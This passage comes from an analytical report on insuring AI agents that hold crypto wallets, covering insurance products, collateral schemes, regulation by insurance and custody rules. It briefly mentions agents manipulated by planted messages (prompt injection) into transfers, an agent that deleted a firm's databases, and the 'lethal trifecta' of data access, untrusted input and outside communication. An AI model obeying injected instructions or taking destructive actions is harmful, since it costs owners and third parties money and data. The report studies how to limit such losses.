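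Caps do not limit the harm agents do to other people. If the same fault made 5,000 agents each pay a $2,000 deposit on a $50,000 contract that their owners did not want, the wallets would lose $10 million, but suppliers could sue for the remaining $240 million. Agents with access to customers' records or other companies' systems could do harm unrelated to their balances. One appeal court ruling can also make thousands of owners liable at once for something they had thought was somebody else's responsibility. Trout and colleagues write that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

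A government backstop is easier to justify for this kind of harm, and its design determines how much taxpayers pay. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which covers American nuclear accidents, ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million and the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion before the government pays. The scheme has made a modest profit for the government. The terrorism backstop that Congress created after the September 11 attacks brought insurers back into a market they had abandoned, but Trout and colleagues describe it as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged moral hazard. If a government copied the nuclear scheme for AI, model developers would pay for a shared failure before taxpayers did.

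## Policies, guarantees and collateral offered for agents

Several companies now sell protection against agents' failures, but a seller can quote a premium without having priced the risk. Suppose a start-up charges $500 a year and promises to repay up to $50,000 if an agent empties its wallet. If the true chance of a full payout is 3% a year, the expected loss is $1,500, and the start-up loses an average of $1,000 per customer each year. With 20 customers whose wallets fail independently, it still has a 54% chance of a first year without claims, during which the business would look very profitable.

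### Who bears the loss

Under an insurance policy, a regulated insurer takes on the customer's loss up to the limit and must hold capital to pay it. The customer bears the deductible and anything above the limit. Many sellers of AI cover are managing general agents, which choose customers and issue policies on an insurer's behalf. The insurer pays the claims, so which insurer backs the policy matters more than how much money the seller has raised.

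A vendor's guarantee covers the vendor's own product. If the maker of an invoice agent promises to refund each customer up to $4,000 of misdirected payments, its shareholders bear the loss. A fault that hit 5,000 customers could cost it up to $20 million, and if it couldn't pay, the customers would bear the loss.

A company can also keep a reserve of its own money instead of buying cover. Suppose a firm has 100 capped wallets, each of which can lose $4,000 in an incident. At the highest incident rate used earlier, 0.05 a year per wallet, it should expect five incidents a year, and premiums of $320 per wallet would total $32,000. If it set that $32,000 aside, it could pay for eight incidents, which would be enough in about 93% of years if the wallets failed independently. But the firm would bear every loss itself, and a fault that hit half its wallets would cost $200,000.

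An agent's operator or a backer can lock up assets as collateral, which a victim receives if the agent fails. The depositor bears the loss up to the size of the deposit, and the victim bears the rest. The victim doesn't have to rely on the depositor's ability to pay, but somebody still has to decide whether the agent failed.

### From silent cover to exclusions

Most existing insurance for agents is silent cover, meaning that the policy doesn't mention AI but may still cover losses it causes. For example, a consultancy's professional liability insurer may have to pay when an agent sends a client's money to the wrong account. Trout and colleagues point out that silent cover makes it harder for insurers to learn about AI losses, because insurers don't separate those losses from other claims.

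Insurers had the same problem with cyber attacks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the concern to the NotPetya malware of 2017, which led to claims on policies written without such an attack in mind. By 2020, Lloyd's required property reinsurance treaties to state whether they covered cyber losses.

Many insurers have started by excluding AI from coverage. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions that took effect on 1 January 2026. They let an insurer exclude claims "arising out of" generative AI from commercial general liability policies. In late 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley filed a broader "absolute" AI exclusion for professional, fiduciary, and directors' and officers' liability. According to Trout and colleagues, American regulators have approved over 80% of the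 AI exclusion forms that insurers have filed.

The ISO wording makes little difference to the owner of a wallet, because general liability insurance mainly covers injury to other people and damage to their property and would rarely have replaced the owner's stablecoins. Berkley's exclusion matters more, because among older policies, professional liability was the most likely to pay when an agent lost a client's money by mistake.

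Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects AI exclusions to create "repurchase demand" as companies try to buy back the cover they have lost. Trout and colleagues object that an insurer that excludes AI has left the market and has no clear way to return, because it stops gaining experience of the risk.

Affirmative cover is growing at the same time. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, older types of policy and exclusions. They found a public position on 461 of the combinations, and classed just over half of these as affirmative cover, 28% as silent and 20% as excluded. They counted a threat as covered if a company named it in its marketing, so they treat their figure for affirmative cover as an upper bound.

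### Five products compared

The table follows Leung and colleagues for the first three products and the sellers' announcements for Cowbell and Harbor.

| Product | Who carries the risk | What it pays for | Highest limit | Does it replace the policyholder's own assets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | Munich Re, with Mosaic bringing in other insurers | A vendor's guarantee of its AI's performance | No figure | No |
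| Armilla AI Liability | Chaucer and Axis Capital | Other people's claims over AI failures | $25 million | Probably not |
| AIUC AI Liability | Insurer not named | Other people's claims over agents' failures | $50 million | Probably not |
| Cowbell AI Liability Insurance | Not announced | The policyholder's losses and other people's claims | Not announced | Yes, for some causes |
| Harbor | Not announced | Losses that get past Harbor's controls | Not announced | Unclear |

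Since 2018, Munich Re has offered aiSure, which insures vendors' guarantees about how well their AI models perform. A vendor might guarantee that its model will catch 95% of fraudulent payments for a year. If the model catches only 90%, the vendor owes its customers compensation and Munich Re covers the cost. The main risk is drift, in which a model gets worse as conditions diverge from its training data. This kind of guarantee suits failures that lower a model's average accuracy. An agent that made 10,000 correct payments and then sent its whole balance to a thief would still be 99.99% accurate, so a guarantee of average accuracy would not cover the loss.

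Armilla launched its liability policy in April 2025 and raised the limit to $25 million in January 2026. The policy emphasises hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which employs the Trout paper's lead author, advertises cover of up to $50 million and ties it to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. According to Insurance Journal (2025), AIUC-1 builds on the EU's AI Act, a risk framework from the American standards agency NIST, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and turns them into requirements that an auditor can check. AIUC tests the agent for vulnerabilities before the customer deploys it.

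Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC set out to provide certification, audits and insurance together. AIUC therefore earns more when more applicants pass the audit that the insurer relies on. This is safer for the insurer if AIUC also loses money when claims are high, for example through a commission that depends on profits.

Armilla and AIUC both sell liability policies, which would normally pay nothing to a company whose own agent sent the company's stablecoins to a stranger. A company that hired the agent from an insured vendor can instead claim against the vendor, unless their contract puts the risk on the customer.

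Leung and colleagues found claims of cover for 44 of the 55 threats in AIUC's public materials, 30 in Armilla's and 12 in aiSure's. These counts measure how broadly each company describes its product. A wallet owner would benefit more from a policy that clearly covered a mistaken transfer than from one that covered 44 threats irrelevant to the owner.

None of the products Leung and colleagues examined expressly covers or excludes the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's term for an agent that can see private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. They advise removing one of the three before buying insurance. A payment agent that reads strangers' messages and can send money has a similar weakness, and a spending cap limits the possible loss. An underwriter could therefore charge less for an agent that doesn't read strangers' messages or has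 a low cap.

### Cowbell and Harbor

Cowbell's policy comes closest to what a wallet owner needs. American businesses can buy it from 1 January 2027, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). It pays after an "AI Incident", such as an agent exceeding its authorised scope, acting without a required approval, producing inaccurate output or being manipulated by an outsider. One part of the policy, Direct Transaction Loss, covers "unrecovered funds lost through manipulation, unapproved actions, or control failures".

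That wording settles much of the dispute over authorised transfers, because an agent can hold a valid credential and still cause an AI Incident. The transfer from Grok's wallet would probably count as manipulation, although the owner could not claim for the 80% that was returned. A claim for Lobstar Wilde's gift would be harder to make. The agent's mistake about its balance might be an AI Incident, but nobody had required it to get approval, and the stranger's story did not cause it to send 52 million tokens. The owner would have to argue that the agent's failure to save its memory was a control failure. Owners who pay in stablecoins would also need the policy to count stablecoins as "funds".

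*Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes one of Cowbell's own examples. An accounts payable agent misreads which invoices have been approved, so it pays some twice and pays some for cancelled orders. One of the suppliers then goes into liquidation. If the agent overpaid that supplier by $90,000 and the liquidator returned $30,000, the claim would be for $60,000, before any deductible.

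Cowbell assesses how a business monitors its AI tools, what authority they have and what controls govern them. Customers who use Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT can supply some of this information through software connections. An agent's authority is the easiest of the three to measure in dollars, because a cap or a restricted key shows how much the agent could send.

According to Bacudo, Cowbell will sell the policy on a non-admitted basis, which means that the insurer does not hold an ordinary licence in the customer's state but may sell there through specialised brokers. Such an insurer has more freedom over prices and wording, which is useful for a new risk, but state guaranty funds generally don't protect its customers if it fails. Chaucer Specialty Insurance Company is the insurer behind Prime One, Cowbell's cyber policy for larger companies (Cowbell, 2026). A different insurer could carry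 the new policy, and the November announcement named none. It also gave no limits or exclusions, and these could remove much of the cover that the broad trigger seems to offer.

Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, combines insurance with control over the agent. According to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026), Harbor lists all of a company's agents, measures the risk of each and blocks decisions that break the company's rules. It measures the risk again whenever an agent's model, tools or data change, so it doesn't rely on an outdated record. Harbor then insures the remaining risk, and argues that paying for losses gives it a reason to measure risk carefully.

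That argument depends on who bears the losses. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor wants to put "its own money" behind the remaining risk. If Harbor bears the losses, it has the incentive it describes, but it also has to pay its staff from the $10 million it raised, and the shared fault in the previous section would cost $20 million. If another insurer bears the losses, customers are better protected, but Harbor's incentive is only as strong as the share of the losses it keeps.

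The distinction between insurance and a guarantee is also hard to see at smaller start-ups. Klaimee, backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, offers liability insurance, a "financial guarantee" and certification, all within 24 hours. A customer needs to know whether the insurance or the guarantee would cover a stolen wallet, and which company would owe the money.

### AgentCover Pro

The Blockchain Deposit Insurance Corporation (BDIC) sells a product specifically for agents' crypto payments. BDIC is a private company, though its name closely resembles that of the public Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Its parent is based in Palm Beach, Florida, and BDIC chose Bermuda for its headquarters, according to Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *Global cryptocurrency deposit insurer launched* (2025).

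BDIC introduced AgentCover Pro in February 2026. Catenaa's *BDIC Unveils AgentCover Pro for AI Payments* (2026) lists cover for agent failures, unauthorised transactions, flaws in smart contracts, attacks on the bridges that move assets between blockchains, and changes in stablecoin value. Prices are meant to change with an agent's behaviour on the blockchain. A follow-up, Catenaa's *BDIC Launches AgentCover Pro for AI Payments* (2026), describes a rollout to wallets and payment companies from the second quarter, with automated processing for smaller claims.

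These announcements don't establish that a licensed insurer carries the risk. BDIC mentions reinsurance, which pays insurers rather than their customers, but it names no insurer or reinsurer. Araullo reported in *Blockchain Deposit Insurance Corp. to offer crypto wallet coverage* that the company planned to apply to become a Lloyd's coverholder. A coverholder issues policies for Lloyd's syndicates, which bear the losses, so even approval would not have made BDIC the insurer. AnchorWatch, which insures bitcoin while letting customers keep their keys, became a Lloyd's coverholder in 2024. Until BDIC identifies the company that would pay a claim, customers can't tell whether AgentCover Pro is insurance or a private promise to pay.

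The product's breadth is also a reason for caution, because nearly all x402 payments are in USDC and a fall in its value would affect almost every customer at once. If BDIC covered 10,000 wallets that each held $50,000 of USDC, a 10% fall would cost $50 million.

Some of the cover is parametric, meaning it pays when a measurement crosses a set level, without an investigation of each loss. This could work for a stablecoin, because anyone can observe its price. It would be risky for theft, because an owner could stage a theft and be paid automatically.

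### Insurer agents that post collateral

Hu and Chen (2026), in *Insured Agents*, propose replacing the insurance company with software. Their starting point is that an agent can abandon its identity cheaply, so a bad reputation doesn't cost it much. Making every agent lock up collateral would fix this, but a new agent may not have enough. In their proposal, a specialised insurer agent locks it up instead:

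1. The insurer agent examines the service agent, deposits collateral in a registry on its behalf and charges it a premium. The service agent may lock up a smaller deposit of its own as a deductible.
2. The service agent shows customers proof of this cover before they hire it.
3. A customer who suffers a loss files a claim with evidence and a small bond. The insurer agent checks the service agent's private logs, then pays or refuses.
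4. If it refuses, the customer can appeal by posting a larger bond, which the insurer agent must match. An outside verifier decides the case. A customer who wins receives compensation from the collateral, and the losing side forfeits its bond.

The service agent keeps its logs in secure hardware and gives only its insurer access, so it doesn't have to publish customers' data. Several insurers can share the work of assessing the agent. One might test whether outsiders can manipulate the model, another might check the wallet's spending limits, and a third might rely on both results when it posts the final collateral.

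Hu and Chen prove that everyone behaves honestly in their model if three conditions hold. The insurer's collateral must be at least as large as the customer's loss. The service agent's deposit plus the value of its future business must exceed what it could gain by cheating. Finally, a customer with a valid claim must gain more from appealing than the appeal costs. If an agent could steal $50,000 and has deposited $5,000, its future business must be worth more than $45,000, and few of today's agents earn close to that much.

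The condition for appeals appears to count the loss twice. With a loss of *L*, a bond of *B* and a verifier's fee of *F*, Hu and Chen require 2*L* + *B* > *F*. But a customer who recovers *L* has only got back to where they started, so the condition should be *L* + *B* > *F*. If a customer has lost $300, the bond is $100 and the fee is $500, their version predicts an appeal. In fact, a winning customer would end up $400 worse off than before the loss, compared with $300 for one who gave up. (The written rules charge the fee to the loser, which would avoid the problem, but the formula charges it to a customer who wins.)

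A bigger limitation is that the proof assumes misbehaviour is a choice. The scheme's penalties could deter an operator who plans to steal from customers, but not a thief who tricks an agent with a planted message (prompt injection), because the thief keeps the gain and loses no deposit. Protection against errors and prompt injection therefore depends on the insurer agent's inspections and the collateral behind them. The insurer agent may also be vulnerable, because the logs it reads to settle a claim can contain the same planted text.

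Failures that hit many agents at once are the hardest to insure. Suppose one insurer agent covers 100 service agents for $50,000 each. If it locks up the full $5 million, it can pay even if they all fail together. But if that capital costs 5% a year, each agent has to pay $2,500 for it, five times the expected loss at a 1% chance of failure. Ordinary insurance is cheaper because one pool of capital supports many policies. If the insurer agent pooled its capital this way and held only $500,000, it could pay for ten separate failures, but a fault that hit 50 agents would leave it able to pay only 20% of each claim. Hu and Chen leave correlated failures as an open problem.

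The collateral can also lose value. If the insurer agent backs a $50,000 promise with $60,000 of ether and the price falls by 40%, only $36,000 remains. It would have needed about $83,000 of ether to cover the promise after that fall. Stablecoins would remove most of this risk. A token issued by the agent network would make it worse, because a widely publicised failure could lower the token's price just as victims needed the money.

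A spending cap makes full collateral much cheaper. If an agent can lose at most $4,000, locking up that amount costs $200 a year at 5%. That is no more than the expected loss at the highest incident rate used earlier, and the money is available even if every agent fails at once.

### No published claims or prices

The public descriptions of these products don't include any figures for paid claims, rates or loss ratios. The loss ratio, an insurer's claims divided by its premiums, would be the most direct evidence of whether the price was adequate, but one year of it would not be enough. An insurer with 100 policies, each priced at $800 and with a 1% chance of a $50,000 claim that year, has a 37% chance of a loss ratio of zero. With the same risk and price, one claim would make the ratio 62.5% and two would make it 125%.

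Limits of $25 million and $50 million therefore show how much insurers are willing to risk on one customer, but not that they know the chance of losing it. Sellers of agent cover could provide better evidence that they can price the risk by publishing several years of claims and premiums for one kind of agent, with the number of policies and the size of the caps. The evidence would be stronger still if insurers kept offering the same cover at similar prices after paying many claims.

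## When insurers act as safety regulators

Some companies that sell insurance for agents promise to make agents safer as well as pay for their failures. AIUC ties its policies to an audit, and Harbor blocks decisions that break a company's rules. Lawyers and economists call this regulation by insurance. If it works, it would also benefit people who never buy insurance, because fewer agents would harm them. Otherwise, insurance only shifts losses from one party to another, and may increase them by making owners less careful.

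An insurer can change what a customer does in several ways. It can refuse to cover an agent that has no spending cap, or require the owner to leave the cap on as a condition of cover. It can offer a discount for a safer set-up, or send an inspector. Groups of insurers also write technical standards and pay for research. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), made the best-known case that these tools can replace some government regulation. *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, their shorter version for the Cato Institute, gives examples. Car insurers often take 20% off the premium of an owner who installs Lojack, a transmitter that helps recover a stolen car. Pollution insurers send engineers to examine landfills. An insurer can also cancel the policy of a customer who lied on the application form, which gives other customers a reason to tell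 the truth.

An insurer decides in advance what is safe and pays if it was wrong. Other ways of making an activity safer don't usually combine the two. Under liability law, a court decides after someone has been harmed, and the company responsible pays. With licensing, an official decides in advance but loses no money if a licensed company causes an accident. A voluntary certifier also decides in advance, but companies can do without the certificate, and the certifier doesn't normally pay when a certified product fails.

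### Safer than without insurance?

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers often have better information than officials and a stronger reason to use it. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer keeps the money it would have paid on any claim it prevents. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs, and win customers from its rivals. Discounts also leave the choice to the customer. If a monitoring tool costs one owner $50 a year and another $500, a $200 discount will persuade the first to install it but not the second, whereas a legal requirement would apply to both.

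Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that insurers mostly repair a problem that insurance creates. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists the failures such critics cite. Insurers have underpriced policies to gain market share, failed to coordinate, and encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information that could be used in a lawsuit.

The disagreement is largely about which starting point to measure from. Suppose an uninsured owner watches an agent closely and has a 2% chance of a loss each year. With full cover and no conditions, the owner watches less closely and the chance rises to 3%. If the insurer's conditions then lower it to 2.5%, they prevent a sixth of losses, but the owner is still more likely to have a loss than before buying the policy. Abraham and Schwarcz call this damage control and think it describes nearly everything insurers do.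 The conditions would have to bring the chance below 2% to count as regulation in the sense that interests a government.

Trout argues that this is most likely where uninsured companies take too little care to begin with, for example because they couldn't pay for the harm they might cause or because their founders are overconfident. There is much less room for improvement where a company already suffers from its own carelessness. By that reasoning, insurance for wallet balances is a poor candidate, since an owner who stands to lose $50,000 has every reason to be careful. (Trout did this research before joining AIUC.)

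### What has to be true

The case for insurers as regulators depends on five premises:

1. Companies need cover, so they can't simply reject the insurer's conditions.
2. The insurer pays when a customer is careless.
3. The insurer can tell careful customers from careless ones.
4. Precautions that reduce claims also reduce harm to other people.
5. Competition between insurers doesn't wear the conditions away.

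Companies often need insurance because someone they deal with requires it. A bank, for example, won't usually lend money on a house without fire insurance. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, says that AI start-ups similarly seek insurance because large customers don't yet trust their products. But the largest companies can insure themselves. Google and Microsoft already own captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company and are poorly placed to discipline it. At the other extreme, a start-up with $100,000 in the bank has little reason to insure against a $10 million lawsuit, because it can lose only the $100,000.

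An insurer pays for the carelessness it covers, but it can reduce what it pays without making anyone safer, by excluding the risk or hiring good lawyers. Trout describes cyber insurers supplying lawyers who stop investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, so that no evidence of negligence exists. This makes the company less likely to lose a lawsuit but more likely to suffer the same break-in again. *The Dark Side of Insurance* objects more broadly that, although each insurer gains in the short term by preventing claims, insurers as a group need risk to continue, since nobody would buy insurance in a perfectly safe world. However, any losses from a shrinking market would reach a single insurer much later, and its rivals would share them.

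The best evidence that lower claims can mean less harm to others comes from workplace accidents. In the 1910s, American states began making employers pay for injuries to their workers regardless of fault. Insurers then had little to gain from arguing about blame, and they sent inspectors and engineers into factories. According to Trout, injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945. Factories changed in many other ways over those years, so we can't credit insurers with the whole fall. But Ben-Shahar and Logue cite more direct evidence that workplaces became safer, especially at larger firms, when insurers tied each employer's premium to its own claims.

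The same paper gives a counterexample. Health insurers pay to treat people injured by dangerous products but do almost nothing to make those products safer, because they don't know which ones their customers use. The manufacturer's liability insurer, by contrast, examines the design, the factory and the warnings. To act as a safety regulator, an insurer therefore has to both pay for the harm and deal with the company that can prevent it.

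Insurers can sometimes judge safety well even with few accidents to learn from. Trout reports that early nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, which was roughly right. A government report of the time estimated one in 20,000 reactor-years. Cyber insurance has been a harder test of how much insurers can observe and whether they can maintain their conditions when competing for customers.

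### What cyber insurance shows

For years, cyber insurers made little attempt to regulate their customers' security. Woods and Moore, in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, interviewed nine underwriters at Lloyd's and reviewed earlier studies. In one of those studies, 45% of the pricing formulas that insurers had filed with American regulators did not include the customer's security. Discounts were too small to pay for most security measures. Brokers, who earn a percentage of the premium, sent applicants to the insurers with the easiest forms, which produced a "race to the bottom".

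Ransomware changed this. Criminals locked companies' files and demanded money to release them, which led to an unexpected wave of insurance claims in 2019 and 2020. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) say in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Insurers also began to insist on better security. The new minimum requirements included multi-factor login (which includes the two-factor login described earlier), encryption and software that watches for intruders on each computer, according to Insurance Business' *Why this soft market could be the most dangerous yet for cyber*. Between 90% and 100% of organisations now use multi-factor login, according to figures from the broker Marsh in Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk*.

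Insurers' loss ratios then fell from 65.5% in 2021 to 44.6% in 2022 and 41.6% in 2023 (Leader's Edge, 2026). This is weak evidence that the new conditions prevented attacks, because a loss ratio also falls when premiums rise. If claims had not changed, a 47% increase in premiums would have produced the fall between 2021 and 2022.

Studies of individual security measures are more useful. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) examined business accounts at Microsoft. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviewed 18 studies, including one in which Marsh matched companies' security questionnaires to their insurance claims. Reinsurance News reports a later result from Marsh.

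| Data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft business accounts | Multi-factor login or none | 99.22% lower risk of a break-in |
| Marsh's questionnaires and claims, 2023 | Multi-factor login or none | Claims 1.44 times less likely |
| Marsh's questionnaires and claims, 2023 | Systems hardened or not | Claims 5.58 times less likely |
| Survey of firms in Israel | Six basic measures or not | 42% reported an attack, against 80% |
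| Marsh, 2025 | Multi-factor login that resists phishing, or a weaker type | 9% lower chance of a breach |

Hardening means switching off features and connections that a system doesn't need. Multi-factor login came last of the eleven measures in Marsh's 2023 study, even though it almost eliminated break-ins to individual Microsoft accounts. Both results can be right, because a company may protect most of its accounts but forget an old one, and an attacker needs only one. Large companies may also face more skilled attackers. The review concludes that how a company sets up a measure matters more than whether the company has it, and that rules requiring particular measures are therefore unlikely to reduce risk much. An insurer that asked only whether an agent has a spending cap would make the same mistake, because the agent might be able to read the email that authorises a higher cap.

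Some of the benefit attributed to security measures in all of these figures may also come from good management. In another study in the review, 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor login paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. A second login step doesn't help recover files, so the companies that used it were probably better prepared in general. In Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), companies that rehearse their response to a break-in are, oddly, less likely to suffer one. Marsh thinks that rehearsals encourage better habits, which is possible, but well-run companies may simply be more likely both to rehearse and to prevent break-ins. Marsh sells insurance and security advice, and Microsoft sells the login system it tested, so both had reasons to publish favourable results.

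The studies suggest that some of the insurers' conditions were sensible, but they can't show that insurance made companies safer, because none of them compares companies whose insurers demanded a measure with similar companies whose insurers did not. Even the Geneva Association (2026), the insurance industry's think tank, calls cyber insurance a "still under-realised" way of governing security.

### Whether falling prices weakened the conditions

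Cyber premiums have been falling since the third quarter of 2023, so the years since then are a test of whether insurers drop their conditions to win business. Dyson (2026) reports average reductions of 7% in Britain, and 19% for companies with revenues of £1 billion to £5 billion. Cover has broadened, while claims have become more frequent and more expensive.

The conditions seem to have survived so far. An industry source told Insurance Business, "I don't see controls regressing", but added that they were not keeping up with attackers who use AI. *Cyber rates are falling but insurers are asking harder questions* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that underwriters now want documented evidence of improvement, not just a completed questionnaire. But these accounts come mostly from people who sell insurance, who would be unlikely to announce that they had lowered their standards. Insurers also lose little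 business by requiring something that almost every customer already has. A better test would be whether they now refuse customers who use the weaker types of multi-factor login. The security specialists whom NetDiligence brings together each quarter say attackers routinely get around these.

Competition has already led some insurers to drop a condition from their crime policies. Inigo, for example, advertises cover that doesn't require the policyholder to verify payment requests. In cyber insurance, insurers imposed their strictest conditions after heavy losses, and S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* describes a scenario in which several years of low prices lead to losses, after which insurers tighten their standards again. If insurers of agents follow the same pattern, they will set their loosest conditions in the early years, when they know least about the risk.

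### Two cases in which insurers pooled what they knew

Insurers have had more success when they worked together. Trout and colleagues point to Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, had inspected wiring for fire insurers at the Chicago World's Fair the year before, and persuaded them to pay for a small laboratory. Its staff tested wires, switches and appliances, published standards for them, and let manufacturers put a label on products that passed. Inspectors later began visiting factories to check that the goods being sold matched those the laboratory had tested.

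One laboratory served many insurers, so a manufacturer couldn't shop around for an easier test, and no insurer had to pay alone for research that its rivals would use. A building inspector could check for the label without understanding the product. Builders, courts and lawmakers adopted many of the fire standards insurers developed, as Ben-Shahar and Logue note, so the arrangement's success depended partly on public law.

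In the mid-1980s, American anaesthetists were paying high premiums for malpractice insurance. Their professional society started the Closed Claims Project, in which insurers were asked for access to the files of closed claims and anaesthetists read them one by one. A single hospital might see a fatal accident once in several years and treat it as bad luck. When reviewers compared the files, they found that many patients had died or suffered brain damage because they stopped getting enough oxygen and nobody noticed in time. Monitors that measure oxygen in the blood and carbon dioxide in the breath could give a warning. The society issued its first monitoring standards in 1986 and later added both kinds of monitor.

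Trout and colleagues credit the project with contributing to a sharp fall in deaths and making insurance easier to get. Anaesthetic drugs and equipment were also improving, so nobody can say how much of the fall the project caused. The project had advantages that cyber insurers lacked. Its files contained details that hospitals would not have published, specialists rather than claims lawyers decided what had gone wrong, and the main remedy was a device that a hospital could buy.

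Insurers of agents can't yet copy the Closed Claims Project because they have no closed claims. They could start with near misses, such as transfers that a wallet's policy engine blocks. If 20 wallet companies shared those records in one format, researchers might find a common cause that no company would recognise alone, which is why Trout and colleagues recommend a shared database of incidents. Liability law would not pay for that database. As the Institute for Law & AI explains, liability makes companies bear the cost of harm to others but does little to fund safety research that benefits everyone.

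An agent may change after a laboratory tests it, a problem Merrill's laboratory didn't face with wires. But insurers could test a spending cap without predicting what the agent will do. The cap works much like a fuse, which cuts off the current above a set level whatever has gone wrong with the appliance.

### What a wallet insurer has no reason to prevent

Insurers' safety conditions could work better for losses from an agent's wallet itself than they did in cyber insurance. Cyber insurers relied on questionnaires because they couldn't see inside a customer's network, while a wallet insurer can check a smart-contract cap directly. That check takes no effort, so brokers also have less reason to steer customers away from it. But many of today's agent owners could easily refuse the conditions by going without insurance, since their agents spend a few cents at a time.

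An insurer that covers only an agent's wallet has less reason to prevent harm to other people. Suppose two precautions each cost $100 a year. A lower cap would prevent $150 of expected losses from the wallet, so the insurer can require it and share the savings with the owner. A restriction that stops the agent from getting into other companies' systems would prevent $20 of expected losses from the wallet and $2,000 of harm to those companies. The insurer would pay only for the $20, so it has no financial reason to require the restriction. Some conditions could even shift losses to others. If the insurer told agents to withhold payment whenever an invoice looked slightly unusual, it would have fewer claims, but honest suppliers would wait longer for their money.

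The $2,000 concerns an insurer only if the law makes the owner or the developer pay it and one of them has liability cover. Comments by the Institute for Law & AI on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) use this point to argue that insurance alone won't make AI companies bear the costs they cause. Victims now bear many of those costs. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, software companies still disclaim all liability in their standard contracts, which courts long ago stopped the makers of physical products from doing.

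The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the maker was negligent, and the maker can't avoid liability to that person by contract. Courts can presume a defect in some cases where the technology makes it too difficult to prove. A substantial update can count as a new product, so agents already on sale may soon come under the new rules. AI companies that sell to European consumers will therefore have more reason to buy liability insurance, and their insurers will have more reason to inspect the products.

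However, the directive covers death, injury and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial loss. A family could claim the cost of restoring photographs that a defective agent erased, but if the agent sent their $5,000 of stablecoins to a thief, the loss would probably count as purely financial. PocketOS could not have claimed under the directive for its deleted databases, because only individuals can claim, and not for data they use professionally. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies, but later withdrew it, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports.

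Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that liability also gives a developer no financial reason to limit harm beyond what its assets and insurance can cover. To make up for disasters that nobody could pay for, the article proposes punitive damages, which a court can set higher than the harm in the case before it.

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that more liability would make most agents safer. They say insurers lack data on risks such as agents transferring funds incorrectly and don't know which safeguards work, and they expect insurers to respond with lawyers and symbolic precautions. Trout's answer is to make developers liable for catastrophes regardless of fault, as with workplace injuries, so that insurers gain less from arguing about blame. The lack of data is a less serious problem for wallets than for the harm agents do elsewhere, because an insurer can measure how far a cap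 on a wallet limits the loss. Both sides want companies to report serious incidents, which would at least give insurers data beyond their own claims.

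## What compulsory cover has done in custody and could do for agents

An owner who dislikes an insurer's conditions can go without insurance, unless the law requires it. Several governments already require digital-asset firms to carry insurance or set aside money for customers' losses. Their experience gives some idea of what a similar requirement would do for agents.

### Six sets of rules

The table compares the rules in six places. The last column gives the share of customers' assets that a firm must keep in cold storage.

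| Place | Must the firm buy insurance? | Does the amount depend on hot-wallet holdings? | Cold-storage minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | No, its own money or a bank guarantee will do | Yes: 100% of hot holdings, plus 50% of cold | 98% |
| South Korea | No, a reserve will do | Yes: 5% of hot holdings, with a floor | 80% |
| Dubai | Yes | Partly: hot wallets need cover, but there is no fixed percentage | None fixed |
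| Japan | No, it must hold a reserve | Yes: 100% of hot holdings | 95% |
| New York | No, it needs a surety bond or a trust account | No, the regulator sets the amount | None fixed |
| European Union | No, its own capital will do | No | None fixed |

The required amounts differ widely. The custodian in the earlier pricing example had $500 million, with 2% in hot wallets. As a licensed trading platform in Hong Kong, it would need $10 million for the hot wallets and $245 million for cold storage. In Japan, it would need to keep $10 million of its own crypto in cold storage, of the same kinds its customers hold. In South Korea, if it traded in won, it would need the minimum of 3 billion won, or about $2 million, because 5% of its hot holdings is only $500,000.

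The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation requires a custodian to have cover of €125,000 or a quarter of its previous year's fixed overheads, whichever is larger. A custodian with fixed overheads of €8 million needs €2 million of cover, whether it holds €500 million for its clients or €50 billion. The same regulation makes custodians liable for losses attributable to them, up to the market value of the lost assets, so the liability can be hundreds of times the required cover.

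### When a firm can use its own money

A firm that sets aside its own money has no outside underwriter to inspect its keys or refuse to cover it. Only Dubai's rules make insurance compulsory in the ordinary sense. In Hong Kong, even a firm that chooses insurance may buy it from a captive insurer owned by its own group.

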